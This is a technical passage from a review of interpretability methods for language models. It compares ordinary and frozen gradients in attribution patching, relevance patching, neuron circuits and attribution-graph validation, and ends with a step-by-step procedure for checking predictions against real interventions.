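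The ordinary gradient predicts an increase of only 1. It correctly includes the effect of adding the new vector but omits the effect of removing the old one, because a small change along the old vector has no effect after normalisation. With the scale frozen, the prediction is exactly 2, since both vectors have the same length and the scale does stay constant.

Nanda suggested freezing the normalisation scales for this reason. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, worked out when doing so would help in a toy model that does nothing except divide a vector by its length. If the patch turns the vector by an angle $\theta$ and makes it $\rho$ times as long, their error formulas simplify to

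$$\text{ordinary: } \sqrt{(1-\cos\theta)^2 + (\rho-1)^2\sin^2\theta}, \qquad \text{frozen: } |\rho - 1|$$

The table gives both errors for a patch that makes the vector 10% longer. Each error is a distance from the true output, which has length 1.

| Angle between old and new vectors | Error with ordinary gradient | Error with frozen scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10° | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 0.51 | 0.10 |
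| 90° | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For this change in length, freezing works better when the angle exceeds about 25°. Replacing a whole residual stream can rotate it by a large angle without changing its length much, which favours freezing, but replacing one neuron's output hardly rotates the stream, so the ordinary gradient works better there. Kramár and colleagues therefore expected freezing to be unhelpful for almost all the components they studied, and left residual streams to later experiments.

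### Recomputing attention instead of freezing it

Saturated attention causes a different error. In the earlier example of a head with weights 0.99 and 0.01 and values 1 and 3, raising the second score by 9.2 swapped the weights and increased the output by 1.96. The ordinary gradient predicted an increase of 0.18, and the frozen gradient predicted no change.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the softmax. To estimate the effect of patching a query, they combine the query from prompt B with the keys from prompt A and calculate the attention weights that result. They use a linear approximation only for what happens after that:

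$$\text{estimate}(q) = (a_{\text{patched}} - a)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

In the example, the attention weights change by −0.98 and +0.98. The gradient of the head's output with respect to each weight is the corresponding value, so the estimate is $-0.98 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 3 = 1.96$, which is exact for this head. The correction for keys works the same way. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

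Freezing the attention weights doesn't help estimate the effect of patching a query or key, because queries and keys affect the output only through those weights and so their frozen gradients are always zero. A correction can avoid relying on the slope of the softmax, but only when the researcher patches the query or key directly. If patching a neuron changes a query several layers later, the estimate for that neuron still relies on that slope.

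The other failure Kramár and colleagues identified comes from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0 instead of −0.9, the estimated total is zero and the component appears not to matter.

The proposed remedy, GradDrop, is itself a stop-gradient. It blocks the gradient through one layer's output at a time, makes a new estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values with a small correction. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in this example gives an estimate of 1.0 and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is $1.0/11 \approx 0.09$, so the component is no longer missed. Because the absolute values discard the sign, the score measures importance but doesn't predict the effect.

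The full method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the query-key correction. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check each candidate with real patching. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components, but it missed many important queries and keys that the query-key correction found. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the same cancellation rarely occurs on all of them.

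This test measures how well a method ranks important components near the top of a list, not whether its estimates have the right size. False alarms matter little because real patching exposes them. An important component far down the list is a worse problem in a large model, where there are too many components to check individually. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

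### Conservation in relevance propagation

Researchers working on a different problem arrived at many of the same stop-gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, explains a network's output by dividing it among the inputs. It starts with a score, such as the logit of the predicted token, and passes shares of it backwards through the layers. Each activation $a_i$ receives a relevance

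$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i$$

where the coefficient $\rho_i$ takes the place of the gradient. The main requirement is conservation, which means that the shares in every layer must add up to the same total.

As explained earlier, ordinary gradients fail this requirement in a transformer because they count products twice and assign a total of zero to the input of a normalisation step. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ali, Schnake and colleagues addressed the problem in 2022 by treating attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. Other work supplied rules for activation functions and gated products, and *AttnLRP* (2024) added further rules for transformers.

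Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the ordinary gradients in the attribution patching formula with the resulting coefficients. They call this relevance patching, or RelP. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching and needs only a few changes to the backward pass.

| Component | Rule | Models in their patching tests that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the scale constant | All |
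| GELU or Swish | Hold the gate constant | All |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient | All |
| Gated product | Give each factor half the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | None |

The last row matters for attribution graphs because they also freeze attention weights. RelP's rules include frozen attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let gradients flow through attention in their tests. Their results therefore support freezing scales and gates, but not attention weights.

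Conservation is a form of reconstruction because it requires the shares to add up to the output on one prompt. It does not guarantee that a share equals the effect of patching an activation, so experiments are needed to check whether the two agree.

### RelP against attribution patching

To test the agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts like the John and Mary example, with the names swapped between the prompts in each pair. They patched residual streams, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs, and measured how much the difference between the names' logits changed. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects, rounded to two decimal places.

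| Model | Residual stream, ordinary | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, ordinary | Attention, RelP | Feed-forward, ordinary | Feed-forward, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
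| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP did better than the ordinary gradient in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvement was largest for feed-forward outputs, including those of the first layer, where Nanda had difficulty. For attention outputs, the ordinary gradient was already accurate in most models, so there was less room for improvement.

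The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62. One model is not enough to establish a trend with size, and the smaller Qwen2 model did well. But the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that correlations above 0.9 in small models will hold in much larger ones.

The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated products, so their improvements must come from freezing scales, gates or both. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the rules together, so their correlations don't show how much each contributed. Baroni and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Small's normalisation scales with constants, and attribution patching did not improve. This suggests that frozen gates may account for much of RelP's improvement in that model, although removing the scales also meant retraining it.

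It is less clear why frozen gates should help. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that ordinary gradients become noisy in deep networks and the propagation rules reduce this noise. The earlier Swish example showed that neither slope always gives the closer estimate for a large change, so an advantage on these prompts might not carry over to a different kind of patch.

Estimates can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If the true effects of three patches are 2, 1 and 0, estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0 have a correlation of 1 but are half the right size. The test shows that RelP better identifies which layers and positions matter for exchanging two names, but not that it would correctly predict how far a logit moves or what happens after a very small change.

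### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) froze attention weights as well. They wanted to know whether a small set of a model's own neurons could explain a behaviour without transcoders or sparse autoencoders.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and a subject-verb agreement task, with examples such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". In the backward pass, they treated the attention weights, the RMSNorm scales and the sigmoid inside Swish as constants. For the gated product in each feed-forward layer, they gave half the gradient to each factor, whereas Golden freezes one of the two factors.

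For each of four versions of the task, the researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and selected those with the highest scores. They then tested the selected neurons on 40 held-out pairs by running the original model with all the other neurons set to their average activations. Faithfulness is the fraction of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains in this test. Completeness is the fraction that remains when the selected neurons are set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better here, unlike the completeness score for attribution graphs.

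Suppose the full model gives the correct verb a logit 4 higher than the incorrect verb, and the two logits are equal when every neuron is set to its average. If the selected neurons alone produce a difference of 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. If setting only those neurons to their averages leaves a difference of 0.4, completeness is 0.1.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Earlier work had suggested that neurons were much less efficient than autoencoder features. In Pythia-70M, for instance, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the model's performance on a similar task, whereas about 100 autoencoder features recovered most of it.

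Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how researchers had defined a neuron. Previous comparisons used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest these activations are better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

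The choice of gradient accounted for most of the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients, using each activation's value on the other prompt as the baseline. They averaged the gradients over ten points, which requires ten backward passes instead of RelP's one. RelP gave better circuits in almost every setting, but it did not help with autoencoders trained on the residual stream. In their own test on Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the two methods about equally good for autoencoder features and RelP better for neurons.

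This result does not mean that RelP better predicts the effect of patching one neuron. Averaging the gradient over every point between the neuron's two values and multiplying by the change in value would give the measured effect exactly, but ten points only approximate that average. The benchmark also changes thousands of neurons at once and checks whether the remaining few can still do the task. A method could select a good group without accurately estimating any member's individual effect.

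Even so, the experiment is useful evidence for frozen gradients because the final test ran on the original model, where attention weights, scales and gates could all change. But the main comparison applied all the rules at once, so it can't show whether freezing attention helped, did nothing, or reduced the benefit of the other rules.

The method also worked without matched pairs of prompts, using zero as the comparison value for each neuron. In another case study, Arora and colleagues traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

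### The Jacobian lens with frozen attention

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a comparison in which attention is the component that changes. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that an internal activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the Jacobian from that layer to the final one:

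$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers source positions, later target positions and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. Multiplying $J_{\ell}$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token. The lens describes what an activation tends to do across many contexts, whereas an attribution graph describes how information moved on one prompt.

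By default, gradients flow through the attention weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests a version that blocks gradients through queries and keys, which keeps only the effect of what heads copy. The paper compares this version with several others on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two tests.

One test used prompts that require an intermediate concept the model does not write down and checked how high the lens ranked that concept. The other removed the concept's direction from the residual stream and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The results were fairly consistent across versions, but blocking the query and key gradients could increase the effect of removing a direction.

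A larger effect means that the model's output depended more on the direction. The test did not compare predicted and measured changes, so it does not show whether the frozen Jacobian predicted the size of the effect more accurately. The effect may have increased because shifts in attention depend heavily on the context, so including them adds noise to an average over 1,000 texts. If so, freezing would be useful for finding general directions without being more accurate on any one prompt.

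The paper gives another example of how the choice of test affects which lens looks best. It compares the default Jacobian lens with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, and the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output. The Jacobian lens agreed least with the model's actual next-token predictions, but on questions that required several reasoning steps, removing its directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those from either of the other lenses.

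### Ordinary Jacobians in large models

Ordinary Jacobians are still needed to study small changes, because they include the responses that stop-gradients remove. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Each matrix maps a change in one residual-stream vector to the resulting change in the next layer's vector, so the analysis covers how a change develops through the layers but not how it travels between positions.

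They multiplied the matrices together to follow small changes through the whole model. To measure how many directions survive, they used the effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{S_k^2}{\sum_j S_j^2}$$

where the $S_k$ are the singular values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. Most small changes at the start of the model therefore die out, or end up pointing in one of a few directions. Training produces much of this narrowing. For OLMo, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 before training and about 42 at the end.

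One or a few directions also dominated Golden's frozen Jacobians, which left open whether freezing caused the narrowing. Ordinary Jacobians show strong narrowing too, so it is not simply a product of freezing. The numbers are not comparable, because Golden measured maps from input embeddings to the output and used stable rank, which gives a different value from effective rank for the same matrix. For singular values of 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.5 and the effective rank is about 2.4.

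Fernando and Guitchounts also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged layer Jacobians came in complex pairs, so the layers rotate changes as well as stretching or shrinking them. They point out that earlier studies, including Golden's, could not detect this rotation because they used singular values. This limitation comes from the analysis rather than from stop-gradients, since a frozen Jacobian can also have complex eigenvalues.

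The 98% figure should also be compared with a random baseline. A random matrix the same size as Llama's, with independent normally distributed entries, would have only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% would be complex. The change during training is stronger evidence that models learn to rotate information. Before training, all of OLMo's layers except the first were almost symmetric. After training, the early and middle layers were much less so.

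Researchers cannot tell from a frozen Jacobian whether a small change grows or shrinks when attention weights, scales and gates respond to it. Do and Thai's directions in GPT-2 Medium shrink when attention is frozen and grow when it is not, so freezing can reverse the result. To find out how often this happens in larger models, researchers would need to compute both kinds of Jacobian on the same prompts and compare their predictions along the directions those models use.

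## Testing the linear model with interventions

An attribution graph reproduces the activations on its own prompt because researchers build it to do so. To test whether it also predicts the effect of changing an activation, they have to make the change in the original model and measure the result. The published experiments suggest that graphs rank influences fairly well over a few layers but can badly misestimate the size of an effect over many layers. The main experiments held attention fixed throughout.

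The choice of model matters because the graph comes from the local replacement model, so a perturbation inside that model agrees with the graph by definition, as *DifFRACT* explains. Some researchers still test circuits there. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which traces memory circuits in AI agents, describes ablating and amplifying features in the replacement model with attention patterns frozen. Such an experiment cannot show whether the original model's attention would have shifted.

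### Patching a feature that writes to many layers

Researchers intervene on a feature by changing its activation and replacing the original output with the altered one. But if a cross-layer feature writes to layers 2 and 3, adding its decoder vector to both as the model runs may count its effect twice, because layer 3 already responds to the change in layer 2.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered feed-forward outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them at those values. After the last layer in the range, the feed-forward layers run normally and can respond to the change. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

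The end of the range determines what the experiment tests. Suppose feature A in layer 1 activates feature B in layer 3, which activates feature C in layer 5. If the range ends at layer 2, suppressing A lowers the input to B, layer 3 recomputes its output, and C can change. If the range ends at layer 4, suppressing A still lowers the input to B, but layer 3's output stays at its precomputed value, so C can change only through A's direct contribution to its input.

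In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended towards the final layer.

The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range after each change. This includes the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks, at least as the replacement model represents them. But it encodes and decodes the activations repeatedly, so errors can cascade. It also tests a single edge less precisely, because other features change at the same time.

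### How well influence scores predict ablations

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after each ablation. They compared this effect with three possible predictors: the feature's influence score, its direct edge to the output, and its activation. The influence score, which sums over all paths through the graph, correlated best with the measured effects. Direct edges came second and activations last, so the longer paths contain useful information.

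They then tested influence between pairs of features. For each source feature, they used constrained patching over its own layer and the next two, and measured the fractional change in each later feature's activation. The average Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured change was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high predicted influence and no effect, or low predicted influence and a large effect.

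Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so predicted influences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would correlate perfectly with measured changes of 90%, 10% and 1%. The test also ignores direction, because influence scores have no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of each measured change. A result of 0.72 therefore supports using the scores to choose which features to study, but not to predict the size or direction of a feature's change.

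Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic. With attention fixed, the source's output reaches the target's encoder through a fixed linear map. Removing a source whose edge has a weight of 1.0 therefore lowers the target's preactivation by 1.0, apart from any change in the normalisation scales, even if the transcoder represents the layers in between badly. Ameisen and colleagues note that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the patching range ends at the target's own layer. Their correlation pools these nearby pairs with more distant ones, so it may overstate how well the graph predicts indirect effects.

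The test is informative for features two or more steps downstream of the one removed, because the experiment does not build in the effects on them. In the chain from A to B to C, suppose the graph predicts that removing A lowers B by 1.0 and C by 2.0. The fall in B is almost certain. If C falls by only 0.8, either the real feed-forward layer responded less to the missing input than B's decoder implies, or something else in the layer compensated.

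The case studies include indirect effects of this kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36+59, reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the later features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. The final 8 matches 9+9, but the corresponding experiment on the 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest. The graph correctly showed which pathway would break, but not what the model would answer instead.

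Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. They usually perturbed several related features together and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried different layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes confirmation more likely. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they reversed them or used larger negative multiples. For the acronym, reversing the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer, and they needed to multiply its activation by −5 to see a clear effect.

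### Perturbing both models in the same way

A broader test is whether the local replacement model and the original model respond similarly to the same perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream of the 18-layer model at one token position, made the corresponding change in the local replacement model, and ran both forward. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones and compared the two differences.

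They used three kinds of perturbation: random directions, feature encoder vectors, and changes to an earlier feature. They consider the last kind the most realistic. The model may barely respond to a random direction, while the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Assuming the error is relative to the original model's response, it follows from the cosine $c$ and the ratio $\rho$ of the predicted length to the true length:

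$$\text{error} = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho c$$

| Cosine similarity | Predicted length ÷ true length | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| None (no change predicted) | 0 | 1.0 |

The reported averages match a prediction that has the right length but points about 37° away from the true response. Such a prediction is much better than predicting no change, but the averages cover only one layer.

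The discrepancies grew significantly over later layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, while its magnitude could become so inaccurate that Ameisen and colleagues call the error catastrophic. Larger dictionaries had worse errors in magnitude and slightly worse errors in direction, even though they reconstruct activations better. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but for the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers.

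Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation scales cause the errors in magnitude. Small overestimates from keeping the old scales could compound from layer to layer. A 20% overestimate of the response at each layer would make the replacement model's prediction about six times too large after ten layers. Freezing the scales in the original model too would test this explanation. If it is correct, the errors in magnitude should mostly disappear.

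The comparison does not measure the error introduced by freezing attention, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both models. Both models therefore omitted any influence that travels through queries and keys. That influence can be substantial. In Kamath and colleagues' Aunt Sally experiment, for example, attention in other heads probably compensated for the intervention.

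### Separating transcoder error from stop-gradient error

When the local replacement model makes a wrong prediction, the cause may be a transcoder feature with the wrong slope, a missing feature, or a normalisation scale that should have changed. The comparison above combines the effects of all three. Removing the transcoder is one way to separate them.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the model's own neurons with frozen gradients. When a graph keeps every neuron, it has no error nodes, so its replacement score is automatically 1.0 and doesn't measure how well the graph predicts interventions. But if such a graph does mispredict an intervention, the error must come from the linearisation, because the graph uses no transcoder. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits have the same advantage, but they tested whether a group of neurons could do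 the task, not how accurately frozen gradients predict the effect of each neuron.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares a stop-gradient method with integrated gradients on Pythia-1B. To score a neuron, the method freezes attention, LayerNorm and the GELU gates, and detaches the outputs of all other feed-forward layers. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 on both lists. Detaching the other layers underweights neurons that act through later feed-forward layers, as the paper acknowledges. The agreement is again only about which neurons matter, not how much each one matters.

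*DifFRACT* reports an independent ablation test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. For each target, it ablates the 30 most important features in the original model. The measured effects correlated with predicted influence about as well as in Ameisen and colleagues' experiment, although *DifFRACT* uses per-layer transcoders. The two tests differ in design, and this one also does not separate transcoder error from stop-gradient error.

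*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) separates the sources of error more directly. Li studied graphs between sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, using the ordinary Jacobian of the layer between them, without stop-gradients. The remaining errors therefore come from the curvature of the model and from how the autoencoder selects features.

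Most of the autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring features active. Suppose the rule keeps two features and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A graph limited to the originally active features predicts only that the second feature's activation falls by 0.2.

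Li compared that standard prediction with one that applies the predicted changes to every feature's score and then reselects the top features. The table gives the median error relative to the true change in activations for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Source feature's activation after intervention | Original features kept | Features selected again |
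|---|---|---|
| 90% of original | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 50% of original | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |

Li proves that selecting again gives the exact answer if the model's layer is linear along the path of the change. The 0.121 error therefore measures the layer's curvature, and most of the 0.739 comes from ignoring features that switch on or off. In autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU, where activations rise smoothly from zero, the corresponding errors were only 0.075 and 0.022. Ameisen and colleagues' features use JumpReLU, which also jumps at a threshold, but Li did not measure how much the jump matters.

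Attention's curvature seems to have contributed little to the error in these small models. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and then reselecting features lowered the error on Li's own autoencoders only from 0.017 to 0.013, averaged over runs with the three intervention sizes pooled. However, Li changed one position, held the others fixed, and looked only at the next layer. The ordinary Jacobian also included attention's first-order response, which a frozen Jacobian omits.

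Selecting features again made the feature predictions more accurate but the output predictions less accurate. Li put both sets of predicted activations back into the model and measured the preference for the correct verb on 4,893 interventions. The average error was 0.285 logits with reselected features, 0.146 with the original features, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

The reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction error changes too. When one feature replaces another, the decoded activation can change sharply while the model's own activation barely changes. The reconstruction error then changes to offset the difference. Li's test held the reconstruction error at its original value, as attribution graphs do when they treat their error nodes as constants.

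The same problem became severe over two layers. Decoding the predicted features at the middle layer and continuing from there gave an error of at least 0.884 at the third layer, while following the change through the residual stream without decoding it gave 0.053. In this experiment, the learned features caused far more error than linearising the model did. The gap should be smaller for transcoders, because they replace only the feed-forward outputs and leave the rest of the residual stream alone. Even so, constant error nodes are a plausible reason predictions in attribution graphs worsen with distance.

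### How the size of a change affects the prediction

The ordinary gradient and a frozen gradient fail in different ways as a change grows. For a change $\delta$, the true effect on an output $L$ is approximately

$$g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the ordinary gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The ordinary gradient omits the second term, which quadruples when the change doubles. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts on this basis that gradient estimates will be least accurate where the second term dominates. A frozen gradient can also have the wrong first term, and that error does not become relatively smaller when the change does.

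The earlier attention head with two equally weighted sources shows the difference. Its original change raised the value at source 1 by 0.1 and its score by 0.2. Scaling both increases together gives these results:

| Size of change | Exact effect | Error of ordinary gradient | Error of frozen gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | −0.012 | 3% | 203% |
| ½ | −0.024 | 5% | 205% |
| 1 | −0.045 | 12% | 212% |
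| 2 | −0.078 | 29% | 229% |

If a prediction's relative error doesn't shrink toward zero as the change gets smaller, its slope is wrong. The ordinary gradient's relative error roughly halves each time the change halves, but the frozen gradient's settles at 200% because its slope has the right size and the wrong sign.

Some effects are abrupt rather than gradual. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolates in small steps between two prompts' residual stream activations after the first layer. In trained models, the output often hardly changes at first, then shifts sharply as the activation crosses a boundary. The paper calls the flat areas stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. They are absent in randomly initialised models, and their boundaries sharpen with training and model size.

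A simple curve shows why no single linear map describes such a transition. Let the output rise from 0 to 1 as an activation moves from prompt A to prompt B, with nearly all of the rise around the midpoint:

| Fraction of the way to B | Actual change in output | Predicted from the slope at A | Predicted by a line from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
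| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.0007 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

The slope at A is accurate for tiny changes but misses the transition altogether. The straight line correctly predicts the effect of full replacement but greatly overstates the effect of moving a quarter of the way. A frozen gradient may resemble either or neither.

Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which a network's feed-forward gates stay the same. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. Counting flipped gates is a poor way to tell whether a change has become too large, because many flips may have little combined effect.

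Plateaus could help explain why Ameisen and colleagues needed such strong interventions. If an ablation leaves an activation within the same stable region, the answer will hardly change even when the feature is part of the mechanism. A stronger intervention may cross the region's boundary, but the graph doesn't show where that boundary is. Ameisen and colleagues suspect instead that each intervention captures only part of a mechanism, and both explanations could be true.

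In a linear model, removing a feature and doubling it change each logit by equal and opposite amounts. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing an autoencoder feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it. Some asymmetry is possible even in a linear model, because performance is not a linear function of the logits. But a test that only removes features could still be misleading about the effects of strengthening them.

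### A procedure for checking one prompt

A researcher can quickly run most of these checks on a single prompt. In Li's timings for Pythia-70M on an A100 graphics card, rerunning the layer for 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, while predicting their effects with the reselected graph took 10.3 milliseconds. The graph is useful for deciding which interventions to try, but there is little reason to rely on its predictions when the experiment takes so little time.

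Choose a source feature and a target at least two steps away, then work through the following checks.

1. **Add up the contributions.** The incoming edges plus the bias term should equal the target's preactivation to within rounding error. If the Jacobian passes through the feed-forward layers with frozen gates, *ADAG* (2026) gives a similar test for each layer: multiply every residual-stream entry by its frozen gradient, add the results over all tokens, and compare the total with the logit. (This version assumes there are no biases.) A failure indicates a programming error, such as a missing scale, a layer number that is off by one, or a nonlinear component that still carries gradient. Passing shows only that the arithmetic is right. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods that guarantee the correct total pass this kind of test trivially.

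2. **Compare frozen and ordinary gradients.** Detach attention weights and scales in the original model, but let gradients flow through its feed-forward layers. Compare the resulting derivative with the graph's signed effect over all paths. A gap means that the transcoder has the wrong slopes or lacks a feature. Then restore the gradient through the scales, and finally through attention. A large shift at either step identifies a response that the graph omits even for tiny changes. (Per-layer transcoders are easier to check this way, since live feed-forward layers may count part of a cross-layer feature's effect twice.)

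3. **Apply the change at several sizes.** Set the source to 90%, 50% and 0% of its activation, then reverse its sign and double it. If the relative error stays about the same as the change shrinks, the slope is wrong. If the error shrinks too, the slope is right and the larger changes run into curvature. A sudden jump suggests that a feature crossed its threshold, a head switched to another token, or the activation left a stable region.

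4. **Run the intervention with attention free, then frozen.** If the two results differ, part of the effect passes through queries and keys, and no edge in the graph includes it. Query-key attribution can then help to identify the features involved. Agreement on one prompt does not show that attention will stay put on another.

5. **Record the normalisation scales.** Divide each scale after the intervention by its value before. A ratio far from 1 means that the graph will misjudge the size of many effects at once, including effects on features unrelated to the source.

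6. **Measure at increasing depth.** At each later layer, compare the predicted and measured changes in both direction and length. If the length drifts while the direction stays accurate, suspect the scales. If the direction is already wrong one layer later, suspect the features. A sharp break at one layer gives a place to look for a feature that switched on or off, or a head that moved its attention.

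Repeating the same intervention while releasing one component at a time can divide the total error among the components. The numbers below are an invented example.

| Experiment | Change in target | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum over the graph's paths | −2.0 | |
| Local replacement model, run again | −1.8 | Features can switch on or off |
| Original model, attention and scales frozen | −1.3 | The real feed-forward layers replace the transcoder |
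| Original model, only attention frozen | −0.9 | Normalisation scales can respond |
| Original model, nothing frozen | −0.6 | Attention can respond |

In this example, the transcoder accounts for 0.5 of the total error of 1.4, the scales for 0.4, attention for 0.3 and switching features for 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the gap between −1.8 and −0.9, which includes transcoder error and the effect of frozen scales but leaves out attention. The components interact, so unfreezing attention before the scales could divide the error differently. Trying both orders shows how much the order matters.
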